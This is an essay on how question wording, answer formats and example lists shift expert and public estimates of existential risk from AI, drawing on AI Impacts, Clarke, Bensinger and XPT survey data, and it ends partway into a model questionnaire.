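AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers three differently worded questions about extinction, assigning each researcher at random to no more than one of them. All three began "What probability do you put on" and asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The "general question" gave "future AI advances" as the cause, and the "control question" gave "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The "100-year question", added in 2023, was the general question with "within the next 100 years" at the end. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the results for 2022 and 2023.

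| Question | Answers, 2022 | Median | Mean | Answers, 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Control | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100-year | not asked | | | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In both years, the median for the control question was twice the median for the general one. Yet losing control is only one way in which AI advances could lead to extinction. Someone might also order an AI system to design a plague, and the system might obey perfectly. Every catastrophe that counts for the control question also counts for the general question, which covers others as well. If C is the catastrophe in the control question and G the one in the general question, then

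P(G) = P(C) + P(G but not C) ≥ P(C)

A researcher who puts 6% on a catastrophe from losing control and 2% on other AI catastrophes should answer 6% to the control question and 8% to the general one. If everyone reasoned like this, each person's answer to the control question would be no higher than their answer to the general one, and the same would be true of the population's median and mean. Random groups should show the same pattern, apart from chance, but they show the opposite. No individual contradicted herself, since nobody saw both questions, but the answers don't fit together as estimates from one population.

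Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, noticed this in the first round that included the questions. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), she called the higher median weird and suggested it might be chance, because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from one to the next. In 2023, 51.4% of the researchers who got the control question answered 10% or more, and at least 41.2% did so for each of the other two. So a difference of at most about ten percentage points in that share was enough to double the median.

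Means don't jump in this way, so they are a better test. In 2022 they differed by 4.8 percentage points, with a standard error (roughly the size of gap that chance alone typically produces) of about 2.7, so the difference could be luck. In 2023 the groups were much larger, and the gap was 3.2 points with a standard error of about 1.2. Chance produces a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is fair if they mean that many researchers see a substantial risk. But the gap appeared in the same direction both times, and chance is not a good explanation for that.

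Ambiguous grammar may partly explain this. "What probability do you put on X causing Y?" can mean either "How likely is it that X will happen and cause Y?" or "If X happens, how likely is it to cause Y?" The two readings give nearly the same answer to the general question, because further AI advances are almost certain, but they can give very different answers to the control question. Someone who sees a 20% chance that humans lose control, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do, would answer 10% on the first reading and 50% on the second. If everyone held these beliefs and one person in ten used the second reading, the mean would rise from 10% to 14%. This explanation is untested, but asking a few of the researchers surveyed to explain their answers could check it.

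A specific cause may also be easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in 1982 at a conference of professional forecasters. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, but the average estimate for it was about three times as high. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break in relations. "Human inability to control" similarly suggests how the catastrophe would happen, while with "future AI advances" researchers have to think of a way themselves.

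### The time limit and the worst outcome

The 100-year limit hardly changed the answers. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean was 1.8 points lower than for the general question, a difference small enough to be chance. Taken literally, the means imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls within the next century. Researchers may believe this, because as a group they also gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. If the danger comes with such machines, most of it might well come soon. But researchers may also have overlooked the time limit.

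An August 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers by Clarke and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. It asked the same people for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time and within the next 50 years. The median answer was 10% without the time limit and 5% with it, and the mean was 23% without it and 12% with it. A 50-year limit excludes more than a 100-year limit, and the respondents came from a different field. Still, a time limit is harder to overlook when the same question also appears without it.

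AI Impacts' 2023 data contain a larger discrepancy. Researchers' mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, but their mean for the worst class in the five-class question was only 9%. The second figure should have been at least as high as the first, because the worst class includes extinction and perhaps other disasters too. The five-class question also asked researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should raise the risk if anything. The most likely reason for the lower figure is that researchers assign less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they consider it alone.

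### The survey from December 2024

AI Impacts ran its survey for the fourth time in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10% of the researchers invited replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

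The wording had not changed, so it can't explain the median's rise from 5%. The mean rose by only about two points, and the 2023 results show that a small change in answers can move this median from 5% to 10%, so it would be misleading to say that concern doubled. The two medians are comparable only because both come from the general question. Comparing the control question's 10% in 2022 with the general question's 5% in 2023 would suggest that concern had halved, although neither question's median had moved.

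Portfolio also gives combined results for three versions of the question. Among 1,489 researchers, the mean was 18.2%, and 51% put the risk at 10% or more. We can't tell from these figures whether the control question again received higher answers. In 2023, the control question's mean was higher than the general question's, and the 100-year question's mean was lower. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the mean for all three versions combined was 16.6%, close to the 16.2% for the general question alone. A survey that assigns wordings at random should report the result for each one, because otherwise readers can't see the effect of the wording.

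### Asking for a year or for a probability

Wording has had much larger effects on forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones. In 2016, for the first survey in the series, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). In the "fixed probabilities" version of the question, researchers named the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the "fixed years" version, they gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years.

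Both versions ask about the same curve, F(y), the probability that the event has happened by year y. One gives respondents a probability and asks for the year, and the other gives them a year and asks for the probability. Someone who thinks the event has an even chance of happening by 2050 should answer "2050" when given 50%, and "50%" when given 2050.

Researchers who received fixed probabilities expected the milestone about 29% sooner than those who received fixed years, after Grace and colleagues adjusted for region, seniority and a few other characteristics. That estimate is imprecise, but they found effects of this framing in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies. The later surveys showed the same pattern. In 2022, the group with fixed probabilities expected an even chance of the milestone within 29 years, and the group with fixed years within 46. In 2023, the figures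 were 17 and 34 years.

If the chance of reaching the milestone is the same every year, an even chance within 17 years implies a chance of about 56% within 20 years, while an even chance within 34 years implies about 33%. Nobody knows which version gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

Surveys about existential risk normally ask for the probability of a catastrophe by a given year or over all time. If the effect carries over, asking "By what year will the chance of an existential catastrophe reach 5%?" would make the same experts look more worried. That is a guess, because the experiments asked about technological milestones, which most researchers expect to happen eventually. Many people think the total chance of an existential catastrophe is below 5%, so they would have no year to give.

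The gap was even larger when AI Impacts asked some researchers about tasks and others about occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation. In 2016, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 45 years, but of doing every occupation only within 122 years. In 2023 the dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and in the latest survey they were 2042 and 2098.

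But more than one word differed between these questions. Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, researchers asked about occupations made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about surgeons may well lead a researcher to choose a later date. Because researchers were assigned to the questions at random, some difference between the questions must have caused the gap, but nobody can say which one. To learn the effect of one phrase, a survey designer has to change only that phrase.

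In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and, for some respondents, added reducing bias to the examples of such research. Across 1,329 answers, there was no detectable difference between the two versions. The examples already ranged from long-term existential risks to public policy, so one more probably did little to change what researchers had in mind.

### Listing the causes

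Such effects arise partly because people judge how likely something is by the examples and reasons that come to mind, and a description can prompt more or fewer of them. Tversky and Derek Koehler published this idea in 1994 as support theory. In one of their experiments, students estimated how likely it was that a death in the United States had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Other students gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, and these added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32%, but separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%.

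In the theory, each description has a "support", s, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The probability that a person gives to A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A divides into A₁ and A₂, ordinary probability requires the parts to add up to the whole. Support theory allows them to add up to more:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose that, for one respondent, "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" has a support of 9. She answers 1 / 10, or 10%. A second version of the survey lists an AI takeover, terrorism with AI-designed weapons, a war that AI systems start, and any other AI catastrophe. If the supports of these four add up to 1.5, her total rises to 1.5 / 10.5, or about 14%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

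Experts also give a catch-all option more total probability when some of the possibilities it covers are listed separately. Koehler, Tversky and two colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to physicians. One group estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50% on average. Another group saw three more diagnoses, all of which "none of the above" had covered in the first version. They gave these three and the new "none of the above" a total of 69%.

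A list can make answers better or worse. More than 90% of deaths in the United States have natural causes, so listing natural causes brought the students' answers closer to the truth, and listing unnatural ones took them further from it. There are no statistics to check estimates of existential risk against. A list may remind respondents of dangers they had wrongly overlooked, or it may lead them to give each item a little probability simply because it is there.

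In Clarke and colleagues' survey, respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other scenarios". The median for "other scenarios" was 20%, higher than for any of the five. Some respondents described these other scenarios, most of which had never appeared in a public write-up. Support theory predicts that if the survey had described three of them, those three and the remaining "other" would have received more than 20% in total, and the original five less. The same is likely to happen with any table of outcomes, including the one at the end of the previous section. It is safer to compare totals only between people who saw the same list. Asking a random part of the sample the overall question without the list would show how much the list adds.

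### Plain words and technical words

Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues studied a smaller change in surveys of American consumers. A long-running survey measures expected inflation by asking people what they expect to happen to "prices in general". People asked this question gave higher and more varied forecasts than people asked about "inflation". The everyday phrase made them think of things they bought themselves, such as food and petrol. People tend to remember the prices that have risen sharply, which pushes up their forecasts.

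Economists would probably be affected less, because they know that inflation means the change in a published index and can translate either wording into that. Experts on existential risk have no such index. "Existential catastrophe" may make them think of a disaster, and "drastically less than it could have been" may make them think of missed opportunities. Even if a designer intends the two as synonyms, as Bensinger more or less did, respondents who start from different examples can easily give different estimates.

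Forecasters, physicians and machine-learning researchers have all given inconsistent answers, so there is good reason to expect wording effects among experts. It is harder to predict the size of an effect in one field from its size in another. If "prices in general" adds a point to an inflation forecast, we can't infer from that how much "drastically less" adds to an estimate of existential risk.

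### The 2020 and 2021 surveys of safety researchers

Comparing Clarke and colleagues' survey with Bensinger's, which came nine months later, seems a natural way to measure how wording affects experts' answers. Clarke and colleagues invited 135 people and received 75 answers. Both surveys reached people at MIRI and three other organisations.

| Survey | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
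| August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| May 2021 | Future drastically less valuable, for lack of technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| May 2021 | Future drastically less valuable, because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |

The 2020 question should have received the highest answers, because its definition was broad enough to include even a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have prevented. Each of Bensinger's questions covered only one cause. Clarke and colleagues meant the 2020 definition to include such wars, but they weren't sure that respondents had noticed. Instead, the narrower wording received higher answers, as it did with AI Impacts' questions, though here several other things changed too.

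In the online discussion of Bensinger's results, one of the people who ran the 2020 survey suggested that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe". Some people may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the definition, because respondents often skip clarifications. The threshold for a drastic loss could also matter. If some of Bensinger's respondents counted a 30% loss as drastic and the earlier respondents didn't, his questions were broader in one respect and narrower in another.

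The samples also differed. Five of the 27 people who gave an affiliation in 2021 worked at MIRI, where estimates were much higher, compared with one of 43 in 2020. Leaving out those five reduces the mean for the intentions question from about 0.40 to about 0.35, still well above 0.23. If we also leave out everyone who gave no affiliation, the mean falls to 0.28 and the median to 0.26. The same 22 people had a median of 0.1 on the safety-research question, the same as in 2020. The mix of people could therefore explain the whole gap in medians for the safety-research question, but only part of the gap for the intentions question. This adjustment is rough because it discards half of the respondents, and people who don't name their employer may differ from those who do.

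Even respondents from the same organisations may not have been comparable. Clarke and colleagues looked for people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI, and included many smaller research and policy groups. Bensinger required only that respondents work on long-term AI topics, so some may have been excellent engineers who had rarely tried to estimate the risk.

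Bensinger also thought the length of the surveys might have mattered. The 2020 survey was much longer than his, so it may have put off people who were busy or less interested. But 56% of those invited answered the long survey, and only 38% answered the short one. Length could still have affected who replied, though there is no obvious reason why busy people would be more pessimistic.

The answers may also have depended on who was asking. Bensinger worked at MIRI and had argued in a public forum discussion, which some respondents had followed, that the risk was high. Respondents may have adjusted their answers towards his, or people who agreed with him may have been more willing to reply. The answer format also differed, as the 2020 survey offered a list of probabilities while Bensinger let people write their own.

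Chance could reasonably explain the difference of about 0.07 between the means for the safety-research question. The difference for the intentions question is about 0.17, which is probably not just chance. It would be nearly two standard errors even if everyone in both surveys had answered either 0 or 1, the widest possible spread, and real answers are less spread out.

Wording may well have contributed, but these data can't show how much. The adjustment for affiliation removes one difference and leaves the others. No organiser gave both definitions to similar people in the same format. Clarke and colleagues could have tested the effect of the wording by giving a random half of their 75 respondents the phrase "drastically less than it could have been".

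### Comparing a new survey with an old one

Small differences in wording make it hard to follow opinion over time. Another team repeated AI Impacts' 2016 survey in 2019 and found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, compared with 5% in both 2016 and 2022. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 team had changed many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence, so the lower figure may not mean that researchers were less worried that year.

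Asking researchers what worries them most shows how they rank their concerns, but only a question about probability can show how likely they think extinction is. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers said they were most worried about existential risk, fewer than named misinformation or jobs. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' results, because a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, which she already sees every day.

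*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a study that asked 241 language models AI Impacts' general question, in exactly the same words, and compared their answers with those of the 1,321 researchers. The wording therefore can't explain any difference between the two groups. But the paper warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, which include published polls of experts. A model's answer of 10% may therefore partly repeat experts' earlier estimates.

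*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that the 2026 survey of a Harvard audience differed from AI Impacts' survey in several ways. One difference was that the organisers told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance of this, with a 50% risk of catastrophe if it happens and a 10% risk if governments step in. She would answer 50% to the Harvard question but 30% to AI Impacts' general question, because 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

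The audience also chose from seven ranges, and the analysis replaced each range with its midpoint. A researcher who wrote "5%" in the 2023 survey would have had to choose "5–20%" at Harvard, and the analysis would have counted her answer as 12.5%. Neither change is likely to explain the whole 34-point gap between the two means. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and that probably matters more.

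To compare the audience's beliefs with the researchers', the organisers would have needed to use the 2023 wording and let people write in their own number. They would also have needed a more typical audience and a recent survey of researchers, since the two groups answered more than two years apart. To measure the effect of the added assumption, they could have left it out for a random half of the audience. With 89 people whose answers varied about as much as the researchers' did, this would have detected an effect of roughly ten points or more.

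## What the answer scale does to small and large probabilities

A survey of the public that accompanied the XPT found a far larger shift between two answer formats than the Harvard survey's ranges probably caused. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked 912 college graduates to answer some of the tournament's questions in percentages. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says it then went back to the same people, showed them a list of events with known probabilities, and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The ten examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

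| What the public estimated | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | First median divided by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The 5% and the 1 in 30 million, which summaries sometimes compare, are answers to different questions. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% risk of extinction means an expected 400 million deaths, and a 1-in-15-million risk means about 530. The percentages fell between the superforecasters' and the experts' medians on both questions, so on their own they would have looked like reassuring agreement. Grace and colleagues mention the result among the caveats to their own survey. They argue that if seemingly unimportant changes in framing change answers a lot, even the combined answer to any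 one question may be a poor guide to the truth.

The AI median was a similar share of the total on both scales, two-fifths in percentages and half in odds. Two rows are limited evidence, but they suggest that people can rank risks fairly consistently while having almost no idea what probability to assign them.

### What caused the shift

The second survey used a new format and new examples. The respondents had also answered once already, and some may have taken the repeat as a hint to reconsider. The institute's figures don't show how much each of these differences affected the answers.

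A later variation shows that the examples affected people's answers. The institute removed the lowest ones from the list and asked again, and Karger says that several people chose the lowest number that remained. He thinks they may have a poor sense of small probabilities, or they may have chosen that number to mean "very unlikely". In the second case, the number reflects its place on the list rather than an estimated probability, so multiplying it by a number of lives would be a mistake.

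The answer format probably matters too. In three experiments on unlikely hazards, psychologists asked for estimates either as "1 in x" or as "x in 100,000". The choice strongly affected the size of the estimates, even when people saw comparison risks.

An experiment with four randomly assigned groups would show whether the examples or the answer format has more effect on estimates of existential risk. Two groups would answer in percentages and two as "1 in X". Within each pair, one group would see the rare events as examples and the other would see common ones, such as a die landing on five. The rare events are easy to express as percentages, since death by lightning is about 0.0003% and becoming president is 0.00001%. People who discussed the XPT result online proposed much the same experiment because they disagreed about the outcome. One expected the examples to matter most, while another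 expected the format to, because people see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections.

### How formats and examples change answers

Anchoring is the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen, even if that number is irrelevant. In an experiment that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

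Examples can also help people estimate small probabilities, as Karger showed during the interview. He asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at about 1 in 50,000 but said nobody yet knows whether giving examples works on average. It worked for Rodriguez because she could compare the two causes of death. Respondents can't similarly judge whether extinction is more or less likely than being struck by lightning, so for them the example is closer to an arbitrary anchor, like the number from a wheel of fortune.

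The "1 in X" format has problems of its own. In *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, a review of research on how people understand numbers, Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) advise against comparing risks in this form. Readers may think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. A survey respondent could make the same mistake and write a larger X to express more worry, or add a zero by accident and make the estimate ten times too small. And if X has to be a whole number, respondents can't give an estimate between 50% and 100%. An 80% risk, for example, would be "1 in 1.25".

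People can also judge the same probability differently depending on how it is written. Denes-Raj et al. found in three experiments that people judge an event less likely when its probability appears as 1 in 20 than as 10 in 200. Schneider and colleagues report that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20 people". If "1 in 1,000" sounds worse than "0.1%", a respondent who wants to sound unworried will write a larger X in "1 in X" than her percentage implies. That fits the direction of the XPT result, but it alone is unlikely to explain a factor of 750,000.

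Asking for percentages probably pushes estimates of rare events upwards. According to *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, people's estimates for events with a probability below 0.5 tend to exceed the true values. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one reason, the "end-of-scale effect". Near 0, an error has much more room to go up than down. Suppose 20 people all believe that a risk is 0.1%, and one of them carelessly writes 10%. The mean becomes 0.6%, about six times what everyone believes, and no slip in the other direction could cancel it. The median would still be 0.1%, which is one reason to report it. Near 100%, the same effect pushes estimates down.

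This gives some grounds for thinking that the public's 5% was too high, but none for thinking that 1 in 15 million was right.

Some respondents also write a number without meaning it as a probability. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and in 1999 Baruch Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found more answers of 50% than a smooth spread of beliefs would produce. The excess was larger when people had to supply a number themselves than when they marked a printed scale. In a survey about existential risk, a few such answers can raise the mean substantially. If one respondent in twenty writes 50% to mean "I don't know" and the others average 8%, the mean is 10.1%.

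Letting people answer in words would make matters worse. Karger recalls that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said that she had to be an optimist and then gave a figure of about 15%. That would make her more pessimistic than the median expert in the XPT. Official definitions of probability words can also be very broad. Schneider and colleagues note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "unlikely" for anything from 0 to 33%.

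### Are experts less affected?

A member of the institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the effect on participants could be smaller and still be large, since the public's answers moved by nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If experts' answers moved by four, their median of 3% for extinction caused by AI would become 0.0003%.

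Karger said in September 2024 that the institute hadn't tried the second format on superforecasters or experts, and no such test appears to have come out since. Indirect evidence is mixed. The XPT's superforecasters used tiny numbers without being asked a "1 in X" question. On extinction from AI by 2100, the highest of their 88 answers was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. People who distinguish one in a million from one in a trillion are unlikely to write 5% merely because the question asks for a percentage. The 29 AI experts mostly kept to the range between one in a thousand and near certainty, so there is less evidence that they were thinking in very small numbers.

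Both groups also saw examples. The background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' final median was 3%. One participant suspected that many people treated the higher published estimates, such as Ord's 10%, as an upper limit and didn't want to look more extreme. The earlier estimates may have been close to what the experts already believed. Even so, a designer who wants independent judgements shouldn't print other people's numbers next to the question.

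The staff member's view is reasonable, and a shift of six orders of magnitude among specialists would be very surprising. A shift by a factor of three or ten would be more plausible, and it would be as large as many of the differences between groups that surveys report.

### A list with fourteen small options

Answer options can also act as examples. Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey offered a fixed list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger objected that such a list signals which answers are normal. A respondent who believes that catastrophe is 95% likely sees many options for low probabilities and few near her own estimate.

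His worry has good experimental support. In 1985 Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how much television they watched each day. One version of the question had options from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other had options from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". About 16% of those who saw the first list reported watching for more than two and a half hours, compared with about 38% of those who saw the second. Respondents seem to assume that the middle of a scale describes a typical person, and to place themselves in relation to it. If a list like the one from 2020 also had the options 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%, it would have 25 options, and the middle one would be below 10%.

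Safety researchers may already have a number in mind, unlike television viewers, who have to estimate a habit they have never measured. The median answer in 2020 was 10%, so at least half of the respondents chose an answer above the fourteen small options. The list may still have lowered some answers. That could help explain why Bensinger's respondents, who wrote their own numbers, gave higher answers, but so could the other differences between the two surveys.

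Clarke and colleagues had a good reason to use fine steps at the low end, because on a scale of whole percentages the smallest answer above zero is 1%. The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. A person who believes that would have to answer either 1%, which is ten thousand times their estimate, or 0%, which means the event is impossible. Differences between small probabilities matter for setting priorities, since removing a 1% risk is worth ten times as much as removing a 0.1% risk.

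The same argument applies at the top of the scale, where the 2020 list was coarse. Someone who puts the risk at 99% gives humanity a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe, ten times the chance given by someone who puts the risk at 99.9%. A project that would improve the future only if humanity avoids catastrophe is therefore worth ten times as much to the first person. A list could have equally fine steps at both ends, but its middle would then be 50%, the answer that people already give when they have no idea. No list of options is neutral, which is a good reason not to use one for the main answer.

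### Methods for very small probabilities

Morris (2023) explains why small probabilities are hard to measure in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. People usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but they give these events too much weight when asked to think about them, so asking the question changes the belief. It is also unclear whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. If they can't, some advocates of precaution would treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger, which is a thousand times higher.

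Morris proposes to test this by checking whether forecasters' judgements about tiny probabilities contradict one another, and by having them forecast outcomes in simulated worlds where the right answer is known. Another idea is to ask only whether a risk is more or less likely than a comparison event. By the time of the interview with Rodriguez, the institute had started a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov. Karger said that some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but he had forecasts from only a few hundred people and didn't know whether the result would last. Such experiments rely on events with known frequencies, and he concedes that moving from these to extinction is a leap.

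A reader of Morris's post suggested asking in steps. Respondents would first choose an order of magnitude, such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000", and then narrow it down. They would not need to know anything about lightning, though the list of steps could still suggest what is normal. The reader also suggested letting people revise their answers after seeing what they imply, which would help with thresholds as well as with tables of outcomes. If a respondent gives 0.20 for a loss of at least 10% and 0.19 for a loss of at least 90%, the software can show her that her answers imply a 95% chance that any loss of at least 10% would also be a loss of at least 90%. She may believe this, or it may only be an effect of priming.

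Another possibility is a scale with equal distances for equal ratios. *The Improbability Scale* proposes

IS = −log₁₀(p)

where p is the probability. Certainty scores 0, and each extra point makes an event ten times less likely. The public's 5% would score 1.3 and its 1 in 15 million would score 7.2. For existential risk the scale has a serious flaw, since everything from 10% to 100% falls between 0 and 1, and that is where many safety researchers disagree. Using log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) solves this by treating both ends alike. On that scale 1% is about −2, 50% is 0 and 99% is about +2. It is useful for drawing a graph of the answers, but few respondents could give an answer in it directly.

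A plain line is easy to understand but gives people little to go by. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a medical project in which experts marked probabilities on a horizontal line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1, and felt uncomfortable with it for this reason. They had to put several marks on the same line and seemed to space them to look pleasing. A designer who asks for probabilities at thresholds of 10% and 90% should therefore avoid putting both on one slider. The experts also struggled to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics, because the cancer was rare. Imagining a hundred futures may be hard for a similar reason, and a count out of a hundred can't express a risk below 1%.

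### A scale for expert surveys

An empty box for a percentage seems the best choice for the main answer. The instructions should allow any number from 0 to 100, including decimals, and give no examples. The box has no middle or lowest option, and respondents can enter 0.02% as easily as 97%. AI Impacts and Bensinger both let people write their own numbers, so using a box would also make the answers easier to compare with theirs.

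After each answer, the software should show the same probability in other forms. If a respondent enters "0.5" as a percentage, it could display "a 1-in-200 chance that this happens and a 199-in-200 chance that it does not", and ask the respondent to confirm or change the number. Schneider and colleagues recommend presenting statistics to readers in more than one format, and this should also help people who produce them. It would catch anyone who typed 0.5 but meant 50%, and it would show a respondent who wrote 99% that she has left only a 1-in-100 chance that the event does not happen. The survey should record both the first number and the confirmed one. If many experts lower their answers at this point, the designer will learn that experts are sensitive to format too.

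Answers of 1% or less, and of 99% or more, need a second question, because "1%" may be a considered estimate or just a way of writing "tiny". The software can offer a choice of roughly 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000, or 1 in a million or less. For the high answers, it should offer the same options for the chance that the catastrophe does *not* happen. These options are examples too, and some people will pick the last one for the reason Karger describes. But only people who gave these very low or high answers will see the options, so they can't influence anyone else, and the original answers can still be used for the main results.

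Anyone who answers exactly 50% should see a short question asking whether they think both outcomes are equally likely or have no idea. This check is more important when people enter their own number in an empty box, since Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin found more 50% answers when people supplied their own numbers. "No idea" is a legitimate response and should have its own line in the results.

Answers of 0 and 100% can also have more than one meaning. Taken literally, 0 means that no evidence could change the respondent's mind, because by the rules of probability evidence can't raise a probability of exactly 0. Few people mean that, and most have probably rounded a small number down, though some may be objecting to the question. The survey should accept the answer and then ask whether the respondent considers the outcome impossible or just too unlikely to be worth a number. In the second case,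 it can ask for an upper limit, such as "less than 1 in a million". An answer of 100% should lead to the same question about the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Researchers should not replace a 0 with a small number without reporting it. Suppose nine people answer 10% and one answers 0. The arithmetic mean is 9%, and replacing the 0 with one in a million or one in a quadrillion barely changes it. The geometric mean, which researchers sometimes prefer for answers that cover many orders of magnitude, is 3.2% with the first replacement and 0.4% with the second, so an arbitrary choice about one respondent changes the result eightfold. If the 0 is left as it is, the geometric mean is 0 regardless of the other nine answers.

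## Draft the questions, test them and report the answers

A designer who has chosen a comparison, thresholds and an answer scale still has to fit them into a questionnaire that busy experts will read properly. Suppose the first draft is:

> How likely is it that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been?

"Could have been" leaves the comparison world open, so the designer names one:

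> How likely is it that the future will be drastically worse than the best future humanity could realistically achieve, judged by your own values?

Then a percentage replaces "drastically":

> How likely is it that humanity will lose at least 90% of the value of the best future it could realistically achieve, judged by your own values?

The respondent still doesn't know what would count as losing 100%. She may also be thinking only of this century, or only of AI. The designer adds the missing information:

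> How likely is it that humanity will lose, from any cause and over its whole future, at least 90% of the value of the best future it could realistically achieve? Value here is judged by your own values, and immediate, painless extinction with nothing taking our place counts as a loss of 100%.

This wording leaves almost nothing ambiguous, but few people would understand it on one reading. The definitions need to move out of the sentence to a place where respondents will still see them.

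### Where to put the definitions

One of the people who ran the 2020 survey of safety researchers suspected that some respondents had skipped its clarifications. *Use and Non-use of Clarification Features in Web Surveys* (Conrad, Couper and colleagues, 2006) reports a web survey about diet in which people could click on a food or nutrient to see its definition. Only 13.8% opened any definition, and 89% of the definitions they opened were for technical terms such as "polyunsaturated fatty acid". People rarely checked ordinary words like "vegetables", although the researchers' definition of that word included potato chips. In a second experiment, 36.5% of respondents opened a definition when they only had to move the mouse over a word, compared with 8.9% when they had to click. "Value", "lose" and "future" are ordinary words too, so experts probably won't look them up.

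The definitions should be visible from the start. *Increasing Respondents' Use of Definitions in Web Surveys* reports that people consulted definitions more when the definitions always appeared with the question than when people had to move the mouse to see them.

Many people skip definitions even when they are visible. Spiegelman and Conrad (2025), in *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, checked whether people stayed on each page long enough to read the text. They did in 29% of cases when the definition was a dense paragraph, and in 65% when it was a short bulleted list. Part of that gap arises because the lists were shorter and took less time to read. Both formats brought answers closer to the intended meaning, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. People were most likely to spend enough time on the first definition, which is a reason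 to put all the definitions together at the top.

### A model questionnaire

The wording below is only illustrative, and it would need all the tests described in the rest of this section.

> These questions are about the value of humanity's whole future, from today onwards, judged by your own values.
>
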